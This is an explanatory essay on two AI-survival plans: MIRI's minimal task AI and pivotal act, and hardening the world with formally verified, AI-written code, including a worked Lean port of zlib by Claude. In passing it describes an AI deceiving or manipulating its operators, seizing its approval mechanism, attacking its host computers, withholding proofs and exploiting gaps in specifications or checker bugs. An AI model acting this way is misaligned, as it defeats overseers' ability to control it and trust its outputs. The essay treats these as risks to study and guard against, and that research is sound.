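# Narrow verified AI in plans for surviving advanced AI: one decisive act or hardened infrastructure

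## The problem both plans try to solve

Researchers have developed two plans for surviving the arrival of advanced AI that use AI for part of the work, under tight limits. In the decisive-act plan, a single careful project builds just enough AI to carry out one narrow task that removes the danger. In the hardening plan, powerful AI writes software and designs together with proofs that they are correct. People accept only those that pass a mathematical check, and companies and governments use them to make the world harder to attack.

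Both plans concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Some definitions are stricter, such as the one in the glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which requires AGI to equal or surpass people on "all or almost all cognitive tasks". Narrow AI does one task or a few very similar ones, such as playing chess or ranking search results. Both plans restrict AI to narrow uses, but the AI itself needs fairly broad ability, since a chess program could not design a new technology or prove a large program correct.

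Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers intend. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives several reasons to expect this to be difficult. People struggle to write down exactly what they want, so the goal they specify differs from the one they have in mind. Even if they specify the right goal, training may instil a different one. For example, a system that learns from human approval might learn to take control of the approval mechanism. And if the system is much more intelligent than its operators, they would be like a chess novice playing a grandmaster in any conflict with it.

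### Why one safe laboratory is not enough

A laboratory that solves alignment for its own system does not stop another laboratory from building an unsafe one. As a toy example, suppose ten developers each have an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If one developer cuts its own risk to zero, the total only falls to 1 − 0.95⁹, or about 37%. Real risks would not be independent, since developers copy each other's methods. They could copy a safe method too, but the outcome would then depend on whether they do. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that solving the technical problems is not sufficient if the world does not adopt the solutions.

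Developers may skip safety precautions even when experts agree on them. GovAI, a research centre for AI governance, surveyed experts on what companies trying to build AGI should do, and noted that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all state this as their goal. The 51 respondents agreed, on average, with all 50 practices listed. But the survey doesn't bind developers, and safety work takes time and money, so a developer who skips it may get to market sooner. A safer approach is competitive if it keeps up, in capability and profit, with developers who do not use it. If it keeps up badly, the likely result is a race to the bottom, in which each competitor drops precautions because the others have.

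Copying makes the problem worse. Convergence Analysis, a research group that has compared AI with nuclear weapons, points out that a finished AI model is far easier to duplicate than a bomb. Thieves can steal it, or its developer can publish it. In *Provably Safe Systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) worry that people can use open-source AI maliciously, however well-behaved the original model is.

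The acute risk period is the time during which some actor is able and free to cause a global catastrophe by building or releasing dangerous AI. The term is central to the thinking of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California. In a fundraising appeal, MIRI (2017) argued that humanity needs a stable period to work out what long-run future it wants, and that people who try to settle such questions in a hurry will get them catastrophically wrong. Ending the acute risk period therefore comes first. It is also a smaller job than deciding on a long-run future, because people can remove an immediate threat without agreeing on what the ideal future is.

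The hardening plan began with the same problem. In *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, David Dalrymple, who writes as davidad, asked how to build an AI system that "helps us ethically end the acute risk period" without creating catastrophic risks of its own.

### Theories of victory

A theory of victory is an account of the steps by which the world gets from today to a state where AI no longer threatens catastrophe. The phrase comes from military planning. Heim and Beauchamp-Mustafaga (2024), in *U.S. Military Theories of Victory for a War with the People's Republic of China*, define it as a causal explanation of why one's own side will win, and say it should account for how other countries will react. It is less than a full strategy, and an article in War on the Rocks, a defence publication, treats theories of victory as the main principles on which a strategy rests.

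AI governance researchers borrowed the term "theory of victory" because they had many policy ideas but no shared view of what the policies were for. In late 2022, Rethink Priorities sent its *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* to 229 people. The survey asked respondents about their theories of victory, and the organisation said it included the question because strategic clarity was limited.

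Convergence Analysis split the idea into an endgame and a strategy for reaching it, and set criteria for both. A good endgame keeps the risk negligible for hundreds or thousands of years and leaves humanity free to change its mind later. A good strategy is plausible and includes actions for somebody to take, so hoping for an unforeseen technical barrier to AGI does not qualify. Together, the endgame and strategy should also work in different scenarios, such as AGI arriving early or late.

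The history of nuclear weapons shows how hard these tests are to pass. According to Convergence Analysis, mutually assured destruction fails them because it works only while the nuclear powers behave rationally enough. The closest historical parallel to the decisive-act plan is Bertrand Russell's 1945 proposal that the United States use its temporary monopoly on the bomb to force disarmament on everyone outside its alliance. The monopoly lasted four years. Nuclear history offers no good parallel to the hardening plan, because one bomb cannot defend against another already on its way, whereas AI can strengthen defences as well as attacks.

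A plan can also remove one danger by creating another. For example, a project that prevents an AI takeover by becoming the strongest actor on Earth does not address the danger of concentrated power. In *Strategic Visions in AI Governance*, Delaney, Kostylew and colleagues compare nine routes through the transition to powerful AI and judge each on the risks of takeover by misaligned systems, war between competing states, and the concentration of power in a small group.

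### The two plans

MIRI set out the decisive-act plan in the 2010s. In this plan, a project with a technical lead over its rivals builds a task-directed AI, which completes limited tasks set by its operators and has no open-ended goals. The project gives the AI only the capabilities needed to end the acute risk period. MIRI called such a system a minimal aligned AGI. It expected alignment to be very hard and every additional capability to make it harder, so it wanted developers to add as few capabilities as possible while working as hard as possible on safety. The operators then use the system to develop some technology that ends the danger. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, called such a decisive action a pivotal act. MIRI described reaching this plan by reasoning backwards, in eight steps, from a good long-run outcome to research that people could do in 2017.

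The hardening plan took shape from about 2023. Tegmark and Omohundro proposed that AI should discover useful algorithms and then write them as programs with proofs of their own safety. A global industry standard would then require powerful hardware to run only such programs. They wanted to start with nuclear weapons and laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens, then move on to the chips that run AGI and the factories that make them. Someone planning a biological attack would be blocked at every stage, because the design software would not design the virus, the DNA synthesiser would not make it, and the drones would not spread it.

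The plan is now more modest than making dangerous AI physically impossible to run. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds a programme that began in 2024 and was meant to build consensus around gatekeepers, safeguards that let an AI system act only if a checked proof shows that it stays within an agreed specification. By May 2026 its director, Nora Ammann, had judged in *Safeguarded AI* that timely international consensus was less likely, and had turned the programme towards making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. Hardening here means changing software, hardware and infrastructure so that attacks fail or do less damage. It remains unclear whether hardening alone would end the acute risk period.

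Four questions put the plans on the same footing:

- What does the AI produce? The decisive-act plan needs one technology powerful enough to change the world's situation, the hardening plan a very large number of programs, designs and controllers, each of them unremarkable.
- Why may anyone trust it? Developers might rely on their understanding of the AI, on a proof about its behaviour, or on a check of what it hands over.
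- How does it change the world? A safe product in a laboratory protects nobody until someone uses it, and a single operator using it once is a different matter from thousands of organisations replacing their equipment.
- What does it require of rivals and of the calendar? One project needs rivals to be far enough behind. Hardening needs enough of the work installed before the attacks come, and in its stronger forms it needs the rivals' consent as well.

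### What a proof is

Trust depends on formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system meets a precisely stated requirement in every case the model of the system covers. Tegmark and Omohundro give the example of a lock that opens if and only if someone uses a correct key.

A specification states precisely what a system must or must not do. For example, a lock must open if and only if the right key is used. If the specification said only that the lock must never open for a wrong key, a lock welded shut would satisfy it, even though the owner couldn't get in. People who write specifications often make mistakes like this, and a proof won't catch them because it shows only that the lock does what the specification demands.

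The manufacturer could test the lock by trying wrong keys. If a key is a string of 128 binary digits, there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible keys, and a machine trying a billion a second since the beginning of the universe would have got through roughly a trillionth of them. A proof would instead show, from the lock's program, that the only instruction that moves the bolt comes after a comparison of all 128 digits, and that the comparison succeeds only when every digit matches. This rules out every wrong key, including those nobody thought to try. The difference matters most when somebody clever is looking for a case the tests missed. Dalrymple and colleagues recall that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, yet users found ways around its safety measures within a day.

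The proof covers only the lock as the mathematics describes it. If the description contains keys, a program and a bolt, the proof offers no protection against a burglar with a drill. A proof about a system that acts in the wider world needs a world model, which is a mathematical description of the environment in which the system acts, used to state and prove claims about its effects. In *Provably Safe AI*, a talk on the same proposal, Tegmark (2023) asked for proof that the laws of physics rule out the harm. For the front door, the world model would have to include drills and windows.

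Proofs about real programs are long, and a person reading one will miss mistakes. A proof checker is a small trusted program that checks each step of a proof, whether a person or an AI wrote it. Checking a proof is far easier than finding one. Dalrymple and colleagues compare this to recognising a needle in your hand rather than searching for it in a haystack, and they estimate that a checker takes a few hundred lines of code. Tegmark (2025), in *Provably Safe AI*, puts it at 300 lines of Python, which a competent programmer can fully understand. People can then focus on the specification and the world model, where the checker would not catch a mistake.

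### Three things called "verified"

Writers on both plans discuss AI that people have verified or can fully account for, but they mean at least three different things by this.

MIRI wanted an AI whose inner workings its developers understand. They should know how the system breaks a problem into parts, which part works on what, and how the parts interact, and they should change the system only in ways that preserve this knowledge. MIRI compared this to secure software, where a professional can explain simply, possibly without a theorem, why no unforeseen weaknesses exist.

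Another is an AI whose behaviour provably stays within bounds. The proof concerns what the whole system does in its environment, and Dalrymple and colleagues hold that the guarantee stands "even if the AI system remains uninterpretable". They sketch a self-driving car in which monitors detect conditions outside the world model and hand control to a simpler backup. This doesn't require understanding the car's neural network, but it does require an adequate mathematical model of roads, weather and other drivers, which would be very hard to build.

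The last is an untrusted AI whose outputs people check. The AI supplies a design with a proof attached, and people run the proof through a checker, so they don't need to know the AI's motives. Failed attempts do little harm because people can discard them. Tegmark reported in November 2025 that AI succeeded in writing formally verified code in 82% of attempts in the language Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. Even the Lean rate only means discarding about three attempts in four.

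However, the check covers only what the AI submits to it. An AI might write valid proofs and also attack the computers it runs on. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest training a proof-writing system that learns only mathematics and computer science and interacts only with a theorem prover. Ammann, whose programme uses general AI agents, still considers it an open question how much of the benefit depends on those agents being aligned and reliable.

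MIRI's wish for systems that developers can fully account for resembles the later wish for proof. Both require people to state and check their assumptions, and good behaviour in tests is not enough for either. But MIRI wanted an account of the AI's own thinking, whereas Tegmark and Omohundro want proofs about what the AI makes or does, which hold whatever its motives. MIRI also cautioned in *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (2013) that the cryptographers' term "provable security" can mislead.

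## The minimal task AI and the single decisive act

MIRI came to the decisive-act plan after scaling back its goals. Around 2013 it hoped to build a "Friendly AI" that would reshape the world for the better. Wei Dai, who has long disagreed with Yudkowsky on this question, criticizes that plan again in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (2025). In the plan's most ambitious form, the AI would work out what humanity would want if people knew more and reasoned better, and then act on the answer. Yudkowsky called this coherent extrapolated volition. By 2016, according to a comment on *What just happened*, a retrospective of alignment research, MIRI was moving to task-directed AI. Such a system needs to finish a job without doing damage, but it does not need to know what a good future looks like.

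### The chain, link by link

In its December 2017 fundraising appeal, MIRI set out the new plan as a chain of eight links. The numbering below is MIRI's and runs from the far future back to the present, so each link depends on the ones after it.

1. A good long-run future for all sentient beings. MIRI thought nobody could yet describe this future with confidence. If someone locks in a flawed vision of it, the flaw may be permanent.
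2. A stable period in which people can work the question out. They could use it to improve their own judgement and to align fully autonomous AGI, a much harder job than aligning an AI for one task. Without a stable period, whoever holds the most powerful AI has to choose humanity's future in a hurry.
3. An end to the acute risk period. If one project behaves impeccably and the danger continues, a less careful project can still destroy everything a few months later.
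4. A technology that ends the danger. MIRI thought several future technologies could plausibly do this but did not name them. If none of them works, or if they all do unacceptable harm, even a perfectly obedient AI is no help.
5. Task-directed AGI to develop the technology. MIRI expected AGI to come before any other invention that could do the job, and expected a fairly small set of science and engineering tasks to be enough. If the work turns out to need thousands of open-ended judgements, the operators need a more general agent, and they face the hard alignment problem they were trying to postpone.
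6. A minimal aligned AGI to carry out those tasks. If alignment fails here, the project causes the catastrophe it set out to prevent.
7. A project with a technological edge (7a) and a thorough understanding of its own system (7b). Without the edge, a rival launches first, or the project skimps on safety to keep up. Without the understanding, the project may have time to make its system safe but cannot tell whether it has succeeded.
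8. Early steering towards AGI designs that people can understand. MIRI expected most designs to be impossible to align afterwards without delays of several years. A project that steers too late must either rebuild, and probably lose its lead, or launch something it doesn't understand.

The plan depends heavily on links 4 and 5, and MIRI offered little support for either. It asserted that a small set of tasks would be enough but did not name them. MIRI's Rob Bensinger later explained that some of these topics were sensitive and that MIRI had repeatedly failed to find wording it was comfortable publishing. That may be a good reason to withhold the details, but without them outsiders cannot judge whether the decisive technology exists. MIRI was also describing only what it saw as the most likely route to success, and a footnote added that the world should put some resources into less likely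 ones.

Some readers took the list for MIRI's own to-do list. Bensinger corrected them in *Two clarifications about “Strategic Background”*, explaining that the list described what MIRI would be least surprised to see if things went well, and that MIRI was not trying to develop AGI. MIRI's own work was on link 8. It studied gaps in the theory of reasoning and decision-making, and hoped to pass what it learned to whichever developers could use it. The misreading was natural, given what MIRI had wanted in 2013. The comment on *What just happened* also relays, second-hand, a former employee's account that MIRI was recruiting for its own serious push towards AGI.

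### Why minimal

MIRI wanted the system to have as few capabilities as possible because developers have to align each one, and each adds another way for something to go wrong. For example, an AI that designs a machine to scan human brains needs a great deal of physics, chemistry and engineering, but it does not need to predict how a particular engineer will react to an argument. Without that ability, it is worse at manipulating the engineers who supervise it.

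MIRI wanted developers of a "minimal aligned AGI" to over-engineer it for safety and also keep its capabilities down, as Bensinger explained in the second of his *Two clarifications about "Strategic Background"*. Some people had read the phrase as "minimally aligned AGI" and thought MIRI was telling developers to do the least alignment work they could get away with and then launch. Building a weak system didn't justify cutting corners on safety, because the developers might have misjudged how weak it was. A good design should work, or fail safely, even if the AI turns out to be much smarter than they intended.

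A reader then asked whether a project could leave a flaw unsolved if it expected the flaw to appear only in larger systems and kept its own system small. The reply was that a project that relies heavily on this for its first AGI is probably in a really bad state. A promising design would never search for solutions to problems that the operators don't want solved. A poor design that searches for them, but lacks the hardware to find them, would behave the same way until somebody added hardware.

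A minimal task AI must still be able to change the world's situation. It is easy to make an AI that is safe because it can do nothing important; Yudkowsky's examples are Google Maps and a rock with "2 + 2 = 4" painted on it. Most tasks that would change the world's situation seem to need general intelligence, so the developers have to find a task for which a system that can do little else is much safer to build than a fully general system. Nobody has shown publicly that such a task exists.

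### The strawberry task

Yudkowsky proposed a test of how much alignment the plan requires. An AI must put two strawberries on a particular plate without doing any harm, and the strawberries must be identical at the cellular level, though not necessarily at the molecular level. No existing technique can copy a strawberry this precisely, so the AI would have to invent very advanced biotechnology. But the task involves no politics and hardly any ethics. It tests whether people can get a powerful system to do a limited job and nothing else.

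In the discussion under Yudkowsky's *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* (2022), Bensinger called this "strawberry alignment". He judged it similar, in difficulty and in kind, to what an AGI would need in order to stop humanity from killing itself with other AGIs. He thought humanity would have "double-digit odds" of surviving and flourishing if people knew how to do it. Those odds could be as low as 10%, even with what he considered the main obstacle removed, because somebody would still have to build the system and use it well. He also conceded that strawberry alignment is likely to be brittle, since it depends on the operators choosing exactly the right tasks and procedures.

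Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who worked with MIRI, doubted that giving an AI a limited task is easier than having it pursue human values. In the instruction "Put a strawberry on a plate without undesirable side effects", the word "undesirable" covers most of what people care about. An AI that follows it must know that breaking a window is bad, that killing the neighbours is much worse, and that warming the kitchen by a hundredth of a degree doesn't matter. Kosoy expected the concept of an agent's utility function, the quantity its choices aim to maximise, to have a fairly short mathematical definition. If so, telling an AI to find out what people value and pursue it might take less specification than telling it to move a strawberry without undesirable side effects.

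Yudkowsky answered that people do not have a known utility function for an AI to find. Developers would have to gather data on human preferences while their systems were still weak, then rely on those data when a much stronger system was considering options nobody had imagined. People could not reliably check such a system, since it could deceive them. He thought it far easier to train corrigibility, a willingness to let operators correct the system or switch it off. Yudkowsky gives good reasons to think Kosoy's alternative is very hard, but he doesn't make side effects any easier to define. Her objection to one part of the case for minimal systems therefore still holds, because developers can strip out capabilities and still be left with a complicated goal.

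### Who could be trusted to build it

In link 7a, MIRI required the leading project to be "operationally adequate", and listed seven conditions:

- strong operational security, so that nobody can steal the system;
- research closure, the ability to keep dangerous results from leaving the project;
- trustworthy command;
- a commitment to the common good;
- a security mindset, the habit of asking why a whole design is sound instead of patching each weakness that someone happens to notice;
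- enough money, staff and computing power;
- heavy priority for alignment work.

Bensinger explained two of these in *Two clarifications about “Strategic Background”*. Trustworthy command meant that everyone in the chain of command understood how difficult and dangerous alignment is, and that managers without technical expertise could not interfere if the technical leaders decided to delete the code or abandon the project. A commitment to the common good meant considering both people alive today and the very long term, with enough humility not to carry out every idea that sounded good.

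These conditions would be hard for any company to meet. Investors would have to finance a product that its engineers were free to destroy. The secrecy required by research closure would also keep out independent experts who might find a fatal mistake. In 2017 MIRI believed that no existing project met all seven conditions, though it saw ways that one could. It promised to say more about the conditions but failed several times to write something it was happy with. In 2022 it published Yudkowsky's 2017 draft mostly unchanged.

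Link 7b, "white-boxed" understanding, is the insight into the AI's own thinking that distinguished MIRI's idea of a trustworthy system from later ideas about proof. This strict standard covers all of the system's AGI-grade computation and every later change to it. If a change makes the AI twice as useful but nobody can explain why, the project has to reject it. A rival with lower standards would accept the change, so 7b is of little use without the lead in 7a.

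This is also why MIRI emphasized link 8 so heavily. Developers usually train AI by gradient descent, which makes many small automatic adjustments to the numbers inside a network, each slightly improving its results. Nobody decides which part of the network does what, so developers who want a full account of how it works must reconstruct one afterwards. MIRI doubted that they could do this in time and wanted designs for which developers had that account from the start.

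### What counts as a pivotal act

A project with such a system must use it for something that matters enough. *Pivotal act*, an entry in Arbital, an online collection of alignment explanations whose main contributor was Yudkowsky, strictly defines the term as an action that will make "a large positive difference a billion years later". Researchers had earlier used "pivotal" for catastrophes too, but by late 2021 they were reserving it for good events that secure a win or drastically raise the chance of one.

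The billion-year standard excludes almost everything people do. Curing cancer is not a pivotal act, because it would leave the alignment problem unsolved. The entry excludes proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, for the same reason. A world government that closely monitored dangerous technology would be a borderline case.

Arbital compares AI development to dealing from a deck in which a red ace is a superintelligence that turns out well and a black ace is one that turns out badly. The other cards are lesser AI systems, such as chess programs and voice assistants. Dealing continues until an ace appears, however many other cards come first. A change that raises the share of red aces among the aces from 10% to 90% is pivotal, but raising it from 50% to 51% is highly desirable without being pivotal, because the game stays much the same.

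Yudkowsky kept the definition strict because he expected people to stretch it. Suppose a funder worried about human extinction offers grants for "AI safety". Making a superintelligent system safe is extremely hard, so a researcher might instead propose a paper they are sure they can finish, on how robotic lorries will affect employment. They might argue that unemployment slows growth, that slower growth makes countries more hostile, and that hostility makes an AI arms race harder to prevent. Each step is possible, but lorry drivers' jobs are one small influence among hundreds on whether countries go to war. With a loose definition, money meant for preventing extinction pays for research that universities would have done anyway.

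A harder case is an AI that can only output machine-checked proofs of theorems chosen in advance, with the proofs deleted after checking. This AI would be very safe and might greatly advance mathematics. Yudkowsky saw no obvious way for it to save the world, since learning that certain theorems are provable wouldn't stop other AI projects. He added that if anyone thought of a way, MIRI would make such systems a high research priority. The hardening plan is in part an attempt to find one, although under that plan people keep the proofs and use the programs that the proofs are about.

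The clearest positive example is a set of uploaded researchers, each a simulation of a particular person's brain that is accurate enough to think as that person does. A task AI that can build molecular machines, but cannot model human minds in any detail, designs a device for scanning brains and running them quickly. Its operators upload fifty researchers and run them at 10,000 times normal speed. In three months of calendar time, each would have 2,500 years to work on alignment, for a total of 125,000 researcher-years.

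The uploads might still fail, leaving humanity in danger. Arbital counts the act as pivotal because the outcome would no longer depend on fifty researchers racing the rest of the world at equal speed. They would have almost unlimited time to check their work. But even this "limited" AI would need to master neuroscience and manufacturing well beyond anything people can do, and copy a human mind accurately without being able to test its method by simulating a whole one first.

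Others most often discuss a much cruder example, an AI that destroys the specialised chips on which AI runs. Yudkowsky has said that he uses this example to be frank about how drastic a sufficient act would have to be. He has also said that he has a different act in mind, for which an AI would be easier to align, but he has not said what it is.

### The objection to planning a decisive act

Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, argued in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022) that some of these plans do harm years before anyone can carry them out. He had in mind a laboratory that intends to use its AGI to shut down every other AGI project by force, perhaps by hacking or threatening competitors. He had met at least a dozen people who seriously thought laboratories should do this.

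The trouble starts with hiring, because the laboratory needs people who will accept a hostile stance towards the rest of the world. Other institutions notice and stop cooperating. As the staff grows, colleagues know one another less well and begin to suspect that some of them won't go through with the plan. Some leave, and rival companies learn from them that the laboratory is willing to violate their property and perhaps risk their lives. The rivals become more desperate to win and take more risks with safety. If the laboratory gets its powerful AI, its staff will feel pressure to use it before anyone can stop them. An operationally adequate project needs patience and a trustworthy chain of command, and on Critch's account, planning this kind of act erodes both.

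Critch also disputed the reasoning behind the plan. He agreed that AGI could cause human extinction, and that if the world lets other projects continue after the first safe one, one of them will probably build something lethal. But he didn't think this meant the first project had to stop them by itself. Well before AGI, he argued, a company will probably have surprising capabilities that it can demonstrate to influential outsiders, who can help bring in regulation. He even thought humanity should have ways to disable AI hardware in an emergency, but he didn't want AGI developers to be the ones planning to build them.

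One commenter replied that people consider drastic acts because they don't expect institutions to listen. The commenter argued that telling these people it is the United Nations' job doesn't help if they can't make the United Nations care, and that "Humanity should do X" is not a plan. Critch had already answered part of this by pointing to future evidence, so the disagreement is about whether such evidence would persuade governments in time.

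The objection also depends on which act is chosen. The first essay is about forcible shutdowns, but uploading fifty consenting researchers violates nobody's property. Rivals might well fear a laboratory with thousands of years of thinking time, but the laboratory wouldn't need to recruit staff prepared to attack other companies.

Two months later, in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch accepted Yudkowsky's claim that no weak act would be enough, but concluded that no single actor should attempt such a powerful one. He argued that many institutions could produce the same result together, through what he called a pivotal process. His example was an "immune system" for the internet, in which networked devices would become far more secure and a network of emitters would use electromagnetic pulses to disable equipment that appeared to be running rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act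 if one laboratory imposed it on everybody, but a pivotal process if several states and companies each designed, built or installed a part. Critch expected the process to be safer, because the change would come piece by piece, and easier, because no one actor would alarm all the others, though he did not predict that it would succeed.

Yudkowsky replied that the proposal sounded less frightening only because it was vague. He said somebody would have to monitor every computer in the world, and he asked what would happen to countries that refused, who would control the emitters, and whether they would stay friendly to the people living under them. His questions are fair, and they show that dividing a plan among many actors doesn't remove the coercion in it. But similar questions apply to any act that he himself proposes without naming it.

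Bensinger's replies were more sympathetic. He welcomed pivotal processes as an option but objected to making pivotal acts unmentionable, because people would then be unprepared if they turned out to need one. He also noted that "safer" can mean either causing less harm directly or reducing harm overall. When American regulators blocked COVID-19 tests early in the pandemic, they reduced the harm from faulty tests, but the shortage of tests did much more harm. Similarly, a careful project that waits for many institutions to agree is less likely to cause a disaster itself, but may give a careless project time to cause one. As a less destructive act, he suggested uploading thousands of copies of the best thinkers, who could monitor AGI projects everywhere and intervene locally before anything dangerous happened. That would avoid mass destruction of property, but a private group would still be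 policing its rivals, which was Critch's complaint.

Another reply was that the laboratory's attitude hardly matters, since an aligned AGI would talk its owners out of a bad act or into a good one. But its advice would come too late to help with the hiring and racing that Critch described, which happen before any AGI exists.

Another critic thought the idea of a pivotal act pushed people towards sudden turns and away from small changes that add up, such as a gradual rise in the share of developers who take safety seriously. This critic gave pivotal acts, as people usually imagine them, a 2–5% chance of being the solution. Bensinger gave pivotal processes about the same chance of being how humanity is saved, if it is saved. Neither had data to settle the matter, and their estimates reflect different views of whether AGI will bring a sudden jump in ability and how likely disaster is if nobody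 does anything dramatic. Critch's predictions about hiring and rivalry are also untested, since by his own account no successful laboratory had adopted such a plan.

### What became of the plan

MIRI's own part of the plan failed first. *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) reports that MIRI's staff had become more inclined to expect AGI before 2035, partly because the program AlphaGo had beaten the best human Go players without any new conceptual breakthrough. Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, forecast only "limited progress" that year in three of the five areas of its published research, including value specification and tolerance of errors. MIRI was moving effort to new research, which it kept confidential for fear that the results would help others build AGI sooner. Its researchers were looking for a way to build AI whose thinking people could follow from the start, without relying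 on gradient descent. MIRI's annual spending rose from about $1.9 million in 2017 to just over $7.4 million in 2020, although part of the rise came from relocating staff during the pandemic.

Soares wrote in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (December 2020) that the project had "largely failed". He and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main effort. He did not know whether MIRI had done the work badly, the problem was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong. He thought progress was too slow given how soon AGI might arrive, though some colleagues still hoped to rescue parts of the project. A MIRI employee commenting on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* (2025) called a research push of 2020 and 2021 the right bet, but said it had produced essentially nothing.

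The failure doesn't show that understandable AGI designs are impossible. One small organisation tried for about three years, and it published so little that outsiders cannot tell which of Soares's explanations is right. But the plan needed such designs before AGI was built, and the people who believed in the plan most had stopped expecting to produce them.

Yudkowsky had also lost confidence in other parts of the plan. In *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, he attributed his pessimism to technical rather than social difficulties. He said that even a handful of projects that cooperated well could do nothing to prevent somebody else from building a lethal AGI three months or two years later.

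In 2023 MIRI made policy and public communication its priorities, with research likely to rank below both. Its policy aim was an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than people. *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024) explains that MIRI had become less hopeful about a technical solution, and that politicians and the public had taken the danger more seriously than it expected, especially after the release of ChatGPT. This gives some support to Critch's earlier claim that striking demonstrations of AI would persuade outsiders, though taking a danger seriously is still far from agreeing to stop it.

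The 2017 plan was to build a safe task AI first, which might then be used to make people more intelligent or upload them. By the time of the 2024 update, Yudkowsky and Soares had reversed this order. They thought that people should not attempt alignment at their present level of ability, and should enhance human intelligence first. Yudkowsky no longer believed that this civilisation would solve alignment even with 30 to 50 years of hard work, because its institutions could not tell real progress from bogus. Wei Dai pointed out that this is awkward for MIRI's new strategy, because if Yudkowsky is right about institutions, policymakers cannot tell that he is right.

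## How a proof makes an untrusted AI's output usable

MIRI wanted developers to be able to follow an AI's thinking, but eventually stopped expecting to make that possible. The hardening plan doesn't require this, because a proof can be checked mechanically even when it was hard to find.

Suppose somebody asks for two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051. Finding them takes a search, but anyone who receives the answer 83 and 97 can check it with one multiplication. Whoever supplied the numbers doesn't have to be trustworthy, because wrong numbers would fail the multiplication.

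A formal proof is a list of steps, each of which must follow from earlier ones by one of a few fixed rules. Finding the list can take years, because there are many possible next steps at every point and most lead nowhere. Checking it only means comparing each step with the rules. Tegmark calls it "vericoding" when an AI writes a program together with its proof. ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026) points out that once the specification is right, only the existence of the proof matters, so nobody has to read it.

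The AI can still cause trouble within these rules. It can withhold a proof, and people cannot tell whether the claim was false, the search failed or the AI held back. It can also exploit gaps in the specification, because many programs meet any given specification and the AI chooses which one people get. A human programmer usually fills those gaps with common sense, but a hostile AI would look for the most damaging program the specification allows. The specification therefore has to be more complete when people trust the AI less.

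### What people still have to trust

A bug in the checker could let a false proof through. Lean, a programming language in which people and AI systems also write proofs, checks every step with a core of a few thousand lines. That is more than the few hundred Dalrymple and colleagues have in mind, but still few enough to audit completely. *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026), an essay from Lean's developers, recommends independent versions of this core in different languages, so that they can be checked against each other. It also recommends keeping the checker separate from the AI, since a company that supplied both would have a conflict of interest.

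Ammann, in *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (2026), suggests hardening the checkers themselves. An AI that tries millions of candidate proofs and gets credit whenever the checker accepts one may well stumble on a bug that lets a bad proof pass.

People must also read the statement the AI has proved and check that the proof is complete. Lean has a command called "sorry" that stands in for a missing piece of a proof so that a programmer can fill it in later. The programmer behind ImperialViolet therefore confirmed that no "sorry" remained in the AI's work.

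Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have also broken formally verified systems through the physical properties of the hardware. In Rowhammer, the best-known attack of this kind, a program reads the same rows of memory so often that bits in neighbouring rows flip, even though no instruction wrote to them. A proof that assumes memory keeps what the program stored there gives no protection against this attack.

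### A worked example: the zlib port

zlib is a compression library written in the language C, and countless systems contain it. In early 2026 Kim Morrison of the Lean FRO, the organisation that develops Lean, had the general-purpose AI Claude convert it to Lean. According to *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?*, Claude had no special training for proofs and very little human guidance. It first wrote a readable Lean version of the zlib format, including DEFLATE, the compression method at its core. That version passed the library's existing tests. Claude then proved theorems about it, and work began on a faster version with a proof that it behaves identically.

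The main theorem covers every string of bytes *d* shorter than 2³⁰ bytes (one gibibyte) and every compression level *k*:

decompress(compress(*d*, *k*)) = *d*

The number of such strings has about 2.6 billion digits, so testing could never cover more than a tiny fraction of them. The size limit comes from the proof rather than from compression. Claude gave the proof a fixed allowance of steps, and the limit guarantees that the allowance is large enough.

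Senjak (2018) had already proved a result of this kind for DEFLATE in Coq, an older proof system, and believed he was the first to do so. The 2026 work was new in that an AI did nearly all of it.

### A program that compresses nothing

A "compressor" that returns every file unchanged, paired with a "decompressor" that does the same, fully meets the requirement, because compress(*d*, *k*) = *d* and decompressing *d* gives *d* again. A compressor that writes every file out twice also meets it if the decompressor throws away the second copy. Claude's port does compress files, but people know this from reading the code and running the tests, not from the theorem.

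Several further theorems would close the gap:

- The compressor always produces a valid file under the published standard, and the decompressor reads every valid file as the standard prescribes. This rules out both of the fake compressors. But somebody must first turn the standard, which is written in English, into mathematics, and no proof can show that they read the English correctly. Senjak accordingly described his main contribution as a "well-tested" formalisation of the standard.
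- The output is reasonably small. The first theorem doesn't ensure this, because DEFLATE lets a program store data uncompressed. Nor can a theorem require every file to shrink. There are 2ⁿ strings of *n* bits but only 2ⁿ − 1 shorter strings, so two files would end up with the same compressed form. A workable requirement is that the output never exceeds the input by more than a small overhead, and is never longer than the output of some simple reference compressor.
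- For every string of bytes whatsoever, the decompressor stops, returns either data or an error, and stays within its own memory.
- The decompressor keeps to a limit on time and memory that the user sets. A valid DEFLATE file can expand about a thousandfold, so even a correct decompressor can overwhelm a computer.

The last two matter most for security. The round-trip theorem covers only files that came out of the compressor, and an attacker can write the bytes by hand. zlib's *A Massively Spiffy Yet Delicately Unobtrusive Compression Library*, the home page of the original C version, lists a recent fix for a flaw that such a file could trigger. An invalid window size in the header could, after a reset, make one function write up to 8 megabytes past the end of a 32-kilobyte buffer. A round-trip theorem about the C code would not have ruled out this flaw, because a correct compressor never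 writes such a header.

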